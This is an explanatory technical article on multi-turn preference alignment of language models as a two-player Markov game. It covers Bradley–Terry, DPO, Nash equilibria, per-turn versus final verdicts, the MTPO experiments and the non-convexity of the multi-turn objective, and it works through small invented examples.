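# Multi-turn preference alignment as a Markov game: non-convex objectives and optimistic gradient methods

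## Preference training and the two-player view of it

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Most methods compare single answers, but multi-turn preference alignment compares conversations, so that a reply can earn credit for what it leads to later. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, treat this as a game in which two copies of a model each hold a conversation from the same opening request, and each copy's payoff is how often a judge prefers its conversation. Their construction extends a simpler game over single answers and takes most of its vocabulary from it.

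### Scores, and the penalty for straying

A language model gives every possible answer some probability and draws its answers at random. This makes it a *policy*, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to request $x$. Preference training starts from a policy that already answers passably, usually after ordinary training on example answers. Training updates this policy but keeps a frozen copy of the original, called the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

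The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for their choices. The link from scores to choices is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats". Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, as in chess ratings. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) gives the higher-scoring answer a two-thirds chance, and a lead of $\log 9$ gives it a 90% chance.

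The policy then changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL divergence, or relative entropy, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

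*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a reward model. Its method, DPO, uses the exact solution to the objective above, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. It follows that, under mild conditions, any policy is the best policy for some score, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. DPO therefore replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio, and adjusts $\pi$ until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the push is strongest where the current log-ratios rank the two answers in the wrong order.

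DPO removes a network and a reinforcement-learning loop. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Three answers that beat each other in a circle

That assumption can fail in a very ordinary way. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three answers, which amounts to these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
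| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Each person has a consistent ranking. If we pick one of the three people at random and ask for a comparison, A beats B with probability 2/3 (persons 1 and 3), B beats C with probability 2/3 (persons 2 and 3), and C beats A with probability 2/3 (persons 1 and 2).

Reproducing this cycle with the Bradley–Terry model would require $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$ each to equal $\log 2$, but the three differences always sum to zero. Any other formula in which the higher score wins more often also fails, because it would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. *General preferences* are preferences that may form cycles like this one.

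A reward model can still be fitted to such data. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a coin toss for every pair and loses the pattern entirely. Small accidents in the data then decide which answer scores highest. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) stress this danger in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: a tiny difference in score can lead to a policy that gives one answer almost exclusively and leaves half of the population unsatisfied. The KL penalty reduces this danger somewhat. By the exact solution above, with $\beta = 0.1$, a score lead of 0.01 raises the leader's odds by only about a tenth. Collapse is mainly a risk when training optimizes the score strongly.

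### The preference game

Munos and colleagues proposed a method that uses comparisons without reducing them to scores. It needs only a *preference oracle*, which is anything that returns the probability that one answer beats another. The oracle could be a panel of people, but in practice it is a network that takes both answers as input together and is trained on people's choices.

Two policies receive the same request and each draws an answer. The first policy's payoff is its chance of winning,

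$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\,x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\,[\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,],$$

and the second policy's payoff is one minus that. The training target is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. The game is symmetric, so each player wins half the time at equilibrium, and no opponent beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time on average.

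*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) had already studied the same object, for problems such as choosing between rankings of web pages from users' comparisons, and called it a *von Neumann winner*. The paper showed that a von Neumann winner always exists because a policy may randomise. A single answer that beats all others may not exist, as the circle shows, but some mixture of answers beats or ties every alternative. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, has an even earlier name for the idea, *maximal lotteries*.

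How far a policy stands from equilibrium is its *exploitability*, the most that any opponent can gain against it beyond an even split:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In the circle, a policy that always gives A loses to C two times in three, so its exploitability is $\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has exploitability zero, since any answer played against it wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Many papers instead report the *duality gap*, the sum of what both players could gain. When a policy plays against itself without penalties, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

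Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also treats a divided population better. In their example, three groups of people each care about one pair of answers and are indifferent about the other two pairs, and the strong preferences again form a circle. The groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. Pure score maximisation gives the same answer every time, and it would switch to a different answer if the smallest group grew slightly larger than the others. The equilibrium gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and those shares change gradually as the population changes. A mixture may not be what one wants from an assistant, though, because someone who asks once gets a single draw from it, which may be the answer they like least.

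When one answer beats every other, the equilibrium chooses it, but a fitted reward model may score a different answer highest. Suppose 51% of people rank A over B over C and 49% rank B over C over A. A narrowly beats both rivals, but a reward model trained equally on all pairs scores B highest, because everyone puts B above C. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the answer with the highest score does beat every other, so the equilibrium and the scores favor the same answer. They can still disagree when the policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues take three answers with Bradley–Terry scores 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and allow only policies that give the first answer twice the probability of the second. Among these policies, a mixture of the first two answers has the highest average score (0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third). Yet the third answer beats that mixture with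 probability 50/99. A high average score and a high chance of winning are therefore different goals, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

Real training restricts the policy too, through the KL penalty. In the *KL-regularised game* each player pays for moving away from the reference policy, and the payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

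This game has exactly one equilibrium policy, which generally differs from the equilibrium policy without the penalty. Some opponents may beat it more than half the time if the penalty is ignored.

### Convex, concave and saddle-shaped

Whether an algorithm can find an equilibrium depends largely on the shape of the payoff. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. For example, $f(u) = u^2$ is convex, and moving downhill on it leads to its only lowest point. A *concave* function is a convex function turned upside down. For example, $f(v) = -v^2$ is concave, and moving uphill on it leads to its highest point.

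In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, let one player pick $u$ to minimise $f(u,v) = u^2 - v^2$ while the other picks $v$ to maximise it. At $(0,0)$, neither player can improve alone. This is called a *saddle point*, after the shape of the surface around it, and in a zero-sum game it is the same as a Nash equilibrium. A game is *convex-concave* if its objective is convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. Most guarantees about finding equilibria concern games of this kind.

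The single-answer preference game is convex-concave. For one request, its payoff is the sum of $\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$ over all pairs of answers. This sum is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each policy when the other is held fixed. Since a linear function is both convex and concave, every bilinear game is convex-concave. The KL penalty adds curvature in both policies, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this curvature is why the regularised game has only one equilibrium. In conversations of several turns, the payoff is no longer convex-concave when written in terms of the policies.

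### Where game-based training stands

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large Google model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Their best version, which trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a version that trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. In these results, the choice of opponent mattered more than the switch from reward scores to a game. Munos and colleagues caution that their method and RLHF used different learned judges, so the experiment only illustrates the method and can't be used to rank it.

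Since then, the theory has advanced faster than the evidence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that an optimistic method, which uses a prediction of the next gradient to choose each step, reaches equilibrium without any KL penalty, provided some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. Most such analyses assume the preferences are fixed and known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the theory of learning them during training is still thin, and that training must deliberately seek informative comparisons. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, consider a single opponent too narrow and train against a population of earlier policies.

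In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue that preparing for the worst opponent is a pessimistic aim, and that it is unclear whether fine-tuning should have it. They also prove that when the part of people's preferences that no score can explain is small, the equilibrium of the regularised game differs from an RLHF solution only by a small correction. The game's advantage over RLHF therefore seems to depend on how circular real preferences are, which a convergence theorem cannot determine.

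### What a single comparison leaves out

All of these methods, whether or not they use scores, judge one answer at one point in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a flight to San José, which could be in California or Costa Rica. One policy guesses California and produces a full itinerary, while another asks which city the user means. A rater who sees only that exchange may well prefer the itinerary. But if the guess wins 60% of comparisons at the first turn and only 30% at the second, because so many users use that turn to correct it, then it wins only 45% on average over the two turns. Training on first replies alone would still reinforce it.

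The way people collect data makes this hard to see. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, a comparison normally covers only the reply to the last message of a conversation. The same problem arises with clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to elicit information from users, and it rewards a question partly for what it elicits immediately. Because that reward ignores later turns, the method adds an estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go.

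Asking more questions does not always solve the problem, since each one uses up one of the user's turns. In the tests in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Scout identified the user's intent fairly often but earned much lower rewards once costs and penalties were included, while GPT 4.1 did well and incurred few costs or penalties. Wu, Viano and colleagues address the general problem by comparing the two conversations at every turn and adding up the results, so that a first reply is also judged by the turns that follow it.

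## Setting up a multi-turn conversation as a game

Wu, Viano and colleagues describe a single conversation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the game, two such processes run side by side and a judge compares them.

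### States, answers and the user's replies

The state at turn $h$ is the whole conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest message:

$$s_h = [x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_{h-1}, a_{h-1}, x_h].$$

Here $x_h$ is the user's message at turn $h$, and $a_h$ (for "action") is the model's complete answer, drawn from the policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$. The user's next message is drawn from $f(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$, and the new state is the old one with the answer and the new message appended. The conversation stops after $H$ turns, where $H$ is called the *horizon*.

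The state contains everything said so far, so earlier messages can influence the next one only through the state, and the Markov condition holds automatically. But this makes the number of states enormous. If the model had only ten possible answers at each turn and the user only ten possible replies, a single opening request would lead to $10^{18}$ different states at turn ten. Exact calculation over states is therefore feasible only in toy problems. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) uses nearly the same setup, but for a model that calls software tools, it uses a summary of the results so far as the state.

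The rule $f$ is part of the environment, so the user is not a player in this game. Both copies of the model face the same $f$, and training does not change it. If someone has scripted the user's messages in advance, $f$ is deterministic. Otherwise training needs real users or a simulated one, and the policy learns to do well with whichever is used in training.

The same formalism covers a single answer if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action and the later user messages are empty. It also covers step-by-step mathematical reasoning, with one action per step. In both cases, nothing random happens between the model's actions. Shani and colleagues point out that this makes token-level extensions of DPO easier than true multi-turn training, where the model does not control the user's messages.

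### Two conversations and one judge

The two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, start from the same request, but each interacts with its own copy of the user, so their histories $s_h$ and $s'_h$ usually differ from the second turn on. Each policy receives only its own conversation, while the judge receives both.

Wu, Viano and colleagues call this a *partially observable Markov game*, because the full state is the pair of histories and each player sees only its own. Most algorithms for Markov games assume that both players see the same state, as in chess, and can react to each other's moves. A deployed model has no opponent to react to, so training has to produce a policy that depends only on its own conversation.

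At every turn the judge compares the two conversations so far, including the newest answers. A player's payoff is the sum of its chances of winning these comparisons, and the target is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} P\big([s_h, a_h] \succ [s'_h, a'_h]\big)\right].$$

Each comparison gives the two players a total of 1, so their payoffs add up to $H$, and a policy that plays against itself earns $H/2$. A policy is an *$\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium* if no opponent can earn more than $H/2 + \epsilon$ against it. Because $\epsilon$ is a total over all turns, $\epsilon = 0.1$ in a ten-turn conversation allows an opponent an average edge of one percentage point per turn.

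Early answers count more than later ones, even though the formula gives each turn the same weight, because the first answer appears in all $H$ comparisons and the last in only one. Wu, Viano and colleagues want to give good early turns extra credit because, they argue, people usually master simpler, earlier tasks before harder ones. This argument suits reasoning, where later steps build on earlier ones, better than conversation, where a user who gets the right help in the end may not mind a clumsy start.

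### A two-turn example

From here on, we use a small example with invented numbers. At turn 1, the model answers A or B. After A, it chooses between C and D at turn 2. After B, it can continue in only one way. The user's replies are fixed, so the three possible finished conversations are AC, AD and B. The table gives the probability that the row's conversation beats the column's.

| | AC | AD | B |
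|---|---|---|---|
| **AC** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **AD** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

We can fit this into the objective above by counting the first turn as a tie. Every pair of first answers then adds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to each player's payoff, so only the comparison of finished conversations matters.

The three conversations form a circle in which AC usually beats B, B usually beats AD, and AD usually beats AC. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of those three statements, so across a group of people with consistent rankings, the three probabilities could add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.5, which would require people whose own choices go in circles, or a learned judge with the same defect. These numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they are not an estimate of how circular real preferences are.

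At equilibrium, the finished conversation is AC 40% of the time, AD 40% and B 20%. AC wins against this mixture with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for AD and B. The equilibrium policy chooses A 80% of the time and, after A, chooses C or D with equal probability.

### Looking ahead: the value and Q functions

To learn what to do at one turn, a policy needs to know how its answer affects the turns that remain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a *value function* gives the expected future reward from a state. Here the reward depends on two conversations, so the value does too. If the players are at $s$ and $s'$ at turn $h$, the pairwise value is

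$$V_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=h}^{H} P\big([s_k,a_k] \succ [s'_k,a'_k]\big) \,\Big|\, s_h = s,\; s'_h = s'\right].$$

The *Q function* is the same quantity after both players have also committed to their next answers, $a$ and $a'$. Two *Bellman equations* link them:

$$Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a') = P\big([s,a] \succ [s',a']\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(\hat{s},\hat{s}')\big],$$

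$$V_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s),\; a' \sim \pi'_h(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a')\big].$$

In the first equation, $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{s}'$ are the next states, after each user has replied. Since nothing follows the last turn, $V_{H+1}$ is zero, and one can calculate the values for earlier turns by working backwards from there.

In the example, suppose one player opens with A and the other with B. If the first player then chooses C 80% of the time, its value at turn 2 is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If it chooses C only 20% of the time, the value drops to 0.26. Whether A is a good opening therefore depends on what the same policy tends to do next.

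A player can't see the opponent's state, so it has to average the Q function over the states and answers that the opponent is likely to have reached. This average can favor a different reply than a direct comparison would. For example, D beats C 70% of the time when both are replies to the same history, but against an opponent who opened with B, C wins 90% of the time and D only 10%. Training only on comparisons between replies to the same message would teach the model to always choose D, so whenever it opened with A, it would lose to B 90% of the time.

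Shani and colleagues build this point into their own Q function, which scores an answer in the middle of one conversation against everything the opponent might do from the opening request onwards:

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{k=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \,\Big|\, s_h, a_h\right].$$

Here $s_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation. The second term is the usual penalty for deviating from the reference policy, summed over the remaining turns and scaled by $\alpha$. Penalising each turn separately is the same as penalising the difference between the two policies' distributions over whole conversations, because the user's reply probabilities appear in both and cancel in the ratio.

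### One verdict at the end or one at every turn

Earlier work on the multi-turn game used a single verdict. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin let the judge compare whole trajectories, while Swamy et al. and Shani et al. apply preferences only at the final step. Wu, Viano et al. use a verdict at every turn. Their formulation includes the final-verdict game as the special case in which all earlier turns are ties.

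Verdicts at every turn can make learning faster, but they can also favor a different policy than a single verdict at the end. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with a very high price, which looks like a mistake at the time but may be part of a good strategy. Suppose this opening wins 20% of comparisons after the first turn and 70% after the second and last. Training with a verdict at every turn discourages the opening because it wins only 45% on average, while training with a single verdict at the end reinforces it because it wins 70%.

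They argue for a final verdict mainly because, as in the San José example, a rater can't tell whether a clarifying question was worth asking until the conversation has moved on. Wu, Viano and colleagues' objective partly addresses this concern because it also counts later turns, where the benefit of a good question appears, but a mistaken early verdict still counts toward the total.

The opposing consideration is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which answer caused a win. A single verdict on ten turns doesn't show which answer deserved it, and the later turns may have little to do with the first. Suppose a better first answer raises the chance of winning the first comparison by 20 percentage points, but the user then changes the subject and the advantage at the end is only 5 points. Detecting a 20-point difference reliably (at two standard errors) takes about 50 comparisons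 for each version of the answer, while detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

Adding up the verdicts from every turn brings some of this noise back. If the first answer had no effect on the nine later verdicts, which varied independently, it would take about 500 comparisons instead of 50. A trainer with a separate verdict for each turn can reduce the noise by ignoring the later ones, but then the model stops learning to plan.

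Judging every turn also takes more work. For a ten-turn conversation, the judge makes ten decisions instead of one. If it rereads from the beginning at each turn, it also reads 55 turns of each conversation it compares instead of ten. The extra work matters a great deal with human raters and less when the judge is a small network. Wu, Viano and colleagues see the extra labels as a benefit because they make the dataset richer and can show which steps of a solution were right. That seems most convincing when someone can check each step, or when the conversation is a series of separate requests. A final verdict is more suitable for a negotiation or a lesson, where success shows only at the end.

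### A simulated classroom

Shani and colleagues tested whether feedback on whole conversations works better than feedback on single turns. They prompted Google's Gemini Ultra to write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher did not know in advance. They then trained two smaller models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one the student, and used preference training to improve the teacher. The judge was a language model given a written description of good teaching.

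For comparison, they trained teachers on single turns with two kinds of feedback. For the first, the judge compared two replies to the same message, considering their likely effect on the conversation. For the second, the judge compared the complete conversations that followed from the two replies. For each kind of feedback, they trained one teacher with RLHF and another with Munos and colleagues' method. For whole conversations, they used RLHF and their own game-based method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which provably approaches the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game under idealised conditions. A variant, MTPO-τ, uses the blended opponent from Munos and colleagues.

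MTPO-τ did best overall. The table shows how often it beat some of the others. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, judged the larger set of comparisons, and Gemini Ultra judged selected ones at two model sizes.

| MTPO-τ against | Flan-T5 as judge | Gemini Ultra, 770 million parameters | Gemini Ultra, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher before preference training | 90.7% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
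| RLHF on single replies | 64.6% | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| RLHF on single replies, played to the end | 63.4% | – | – |
| RLHF on whole conversations | 58.8% | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The second row shows a range because the two teachers' published win rates against each other add up to slightly more than 100%.

The third row is the most informative because that baseline lost even though its judge saw how the conversation went after each reply. Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons. Estimates of how a conversation will continue become outdated as the policy changes, and comparing replies to the same message never tests one path through the conversation against another, as in the choice between C and D above.

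With single-turn feedback, RLHF beat the game-based method 62.8% of the time when the judge compared replies directly, and 56.8% when it compared the resulting conversations. Shani and colleagues suspect that the single-turn judge was inaccurate and that the game-based method followed its errors further. With feedback on whole conversations, the game-based method beat RLHF.

A second test used a simulated car dealer, where the sale price gives an exact score. When the methods could query the true score or preference during training, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4, and MTPO, which used only comparisons, reached 57.1. When both had to learn a judge from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF reached 53.2. MTPO's lead here is surprising because the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model, so a score could represent them perfectly. Shani and colleagues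 suggest that a network trained to compare two conversations may generalise better than one trained to score them.

All this evidence is from 2024 and concerns small models and simulated users. In the classroom trial, Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so the results show how well each teacher model learned Gemini Ultra's preferences. The trials also don't settle whether to use final or per-turn verdicts, because their single-turn baselines optimised each reply separately, whereas Wu, Viano and colleagues add up the verdicts on all later turns. A 2025 trial by Wu, Viano and colleagues was less favorable to planning, as scoring all the remaining turns led to about the same final win rate as scoring only the current one.

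### Is equilibrium the right target?

A method for finding the equilibrium is of little use if the equilibrium is a bad policy. Koriyama and Liang's doubt about preparing for the worst opponent applies to conversations as much as to single answers. It is also still unclear how circular real preferences are. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) cites, as a reason to drop scores altogether, a proof that circles arise with high probability under one standard model of random preferences, but real raters may be more orderly than that model assumes.

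Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which properties of people's preferences survive in the equilibrium. They study single answers and let the payoff be any function $\Psi$ of the probability of winning. With $\Psi(t) = t$ this is the ordinary preference game. With $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$ and Bradley–Terry preferences, it becomes RLHF without the KL penalty. Assuming that no two answers tie, they prove the following:

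- If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always gives it, provided that $\Psi(t)$ is below $\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2})$ for every losing probability and at least $\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2})$ for every winning one. The exact sizes don't matter.
- If no answer beats all the others, there is still a smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, the *Smith set*. For $\Psi$ continuous at $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the equilibrium stays inside this group exactly when, in addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2})$. It then also mixes several answers.

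Under the first result, a learned judge can be wrong about every margin and still lead to the right answer, as long as it gets each majority right and scores an answer compared with itself as a tie. The second result is more demanding because it requires the judge's probabilities for "A beats B" and "B beats A" to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several judges in practical use, including the one in Munos and colleagues' work, do not guarantee this. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first would break the condition, but averaging its verdicts over both orders restores it.

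These results extend to conversations if we treat a complete plan, which gives an answer for every possible history, as a single "answer" and use its average win rate over the turns as the preference. In the running example, all three finished conversations are in the Smith set, so the equilibrium may use any of them, but it would never use a fourth conversation that lost to all three.

The equilibrium does not, in general, reproduce the proportions of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other options, the equilibrium gives A every time, and the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable choice of $\Psi$ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a given target policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Whether this mismatch is a flaw depends on the question. A 60/40 split may be fairer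 for a matter of taste, but on a factual question where 40% of raters are mistaken, it would make the model wrong 40% of the time.

### Uncertain judges and more than two players

When a majority is narrow, it is hard to tell which response wins. Suppose that in the running example AD is estimated to beat AC 51% of the time instead of 70%. The equilibrium then plays AC and AD about 49% of the time each and B about 1%. If the true figure is 49%, AC beats both rivals and the equilibrium always plays AC. A two-point error in one comparison can therefore change AD's share from about half to zero. A KL penalty smooths out this jump, but it also holds the policy closer to the reference.

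Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem *fragile consensus*. They address it, again for single answers, by letting the adversary choose the preferences as well as the opposing policy. The adversary may pick any preference probabilities whose KL divergence from the estimated ones, summed over all pairs of answers, is at most a budget $\rho$. Turning an estimated 55% majority into a tie adds only 0.005 to this total, while turning 70% into a tie adds 0.087, so narrow majorities are the easiest to attack. If the true preferences lie within the budget, the solution has a guaranteed minimum performance against every opponent.

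The resulting problem is hard to solve because the worst preferences and the worst opponent depend on each other. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replace the fixed budget with a weighted penalty on changing the preferences, which gives a four-player game between the policy, its opponent, the preferences and the penalty weight. Apart from a small truncation error, the value of this game never exceeds the true worst case, so the guarantee still holds. The value is lower than the true worst case by at most $\rho$ times the smallest allowed weight, and their analysis requires that weight to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\rho = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound on this gap can be as small as 0.025. With $\tau = 0.01$ it is at least 0.25, which is too loose to be very useful.

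In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the robust policy had a better worst case than the method of Munos and colleagues on every small problem where the worst case could be calculated. On summarisation, outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantees.

Another response to disagreement is to add players. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues let each policy compete against a group of $n-1$ others, with its own KL penalty. They argue that training against one opponent at a time makes a policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. The judge compares one answer with a group of answers. For preferences that come from scores, the paper replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to several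 options.

Wu, Huang and colleagues prove convergence only for players that share one judge, and in that case the extra players may add little. In the idealised update, each new policy combines the geometric mean of the other players' policies with their average preference verdicts. If all players start from the same reference policy, they remain identical, and the update reduces to ordinary self-play against one opponent. The extra players matter only if they differ, for instance because some are earlier versions of the policy. Wu, Huang and colleagues also propose a version for judges that disagree, which is closer to the problem that motivates the work, but they give no formal guarantee for it.

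## Why the objective is neither convex nor concave

The multi-turn game isn't convex-concave in the probabilities of the two policies, so most guarantees about finding an equilibrium don't apply to it. "Neither convex nor concave" can describe three different properties of such a game, and only one of them comes from having several turns.

### Two players, several turns, many weights

In the game $f(x,y) = xy$, one player picks $x$ to minimise $f$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. Along the line $y = x$ the function is $x^2$, which curves upward, and along $y = -x$ it is $-x^2$, which curves downward, so $f$ is neither convex nor concave in the two variables together. This causes no difficulty because each player controls only one variable, and $f$ is linear in that variable when the other is fixed. The single-answer preference game is likewise linear in each player's choice when the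 other's is fixed.

A reply at turn 2 of a conversation matters only if the answer at turn 1 led there, so a player's payoff multiplies a probability from turn 1 by a probability from turn 2, and the same player chooses both. This product arises even without competition. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) points out that the objective is already non-concave in ordinary reinforcement learning with a single agent.

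The weights of a neural network add non-convexity of their own, even with one turn. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If the better answer beats a fixed opponent 90% of the time and the worse one 50%, the payoff is $0.5 + 0.4\,\sigma(\theta)$. This payoff is linear in $\sigma(\theta)$, but it is convex in $\theta$ when $\theta$ is negative and concave when $\theta$ is positive. All neural network training has this difficulty, and rewriting the game doesn't remove it.

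The rest of this section covers the difficulty that multiple turns create. A policy here is a table with one adjustable probability for each answer in each state.

### The running example against a fixed opponent

In the running example, let the opponent always play B. The player opens with A with probability $p$ and, after A, continues with C with probability $q$. AC beats B 90% of the time, AD beats it 10% of the time, and B against itself is a tie, so the player's value is

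$$V(p,q) = 0.5\,(1-p) + p\,[\,0.9q + 0.1(1-q)\,] = 0.5 - 0.4p + 0.8pq.$$

With $q$ fixed this is a straight line in $p$, and with $p$ fixed it is a straight line in $q$. It curves only when both change. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian of $V$ has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8. $V$ curves upward when $p$ and $q$ rise together, and downward when one rises while the other falls. A convex function's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and a concave function's has no positive ones, so $V$ is neither convex nor concave.

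We can check this without calculus by comparing two policies with their midpoint, which is $p = q = 0.5$ for both pairs below.

| Policies $(p,q)$ | Their values | Average of the values | Value of the halfway policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first row the graph dips below the straight line between the two policies, which a concave function never does. In the second row it rises above the line, which a convex function never does.

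In the first row, one policy never opens with A, and the other opens with A and always follows with C. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that opens with A half the time and continues half of those conversations with D. The conversation AD loses to B 90% of the time, and neither original policy would ever produce it. Flipping a coin once before the conversation and following the chosen policy throughout would score the full 0.7.

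The objective's lack of convexity and concavity matters because many algorithms for games cycle and approach equilibrium only on average. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the analysis of such averages depends critically on convexity and concavity. Averaging policies state by state is therefore not guaranteed to approach equilibrium here.

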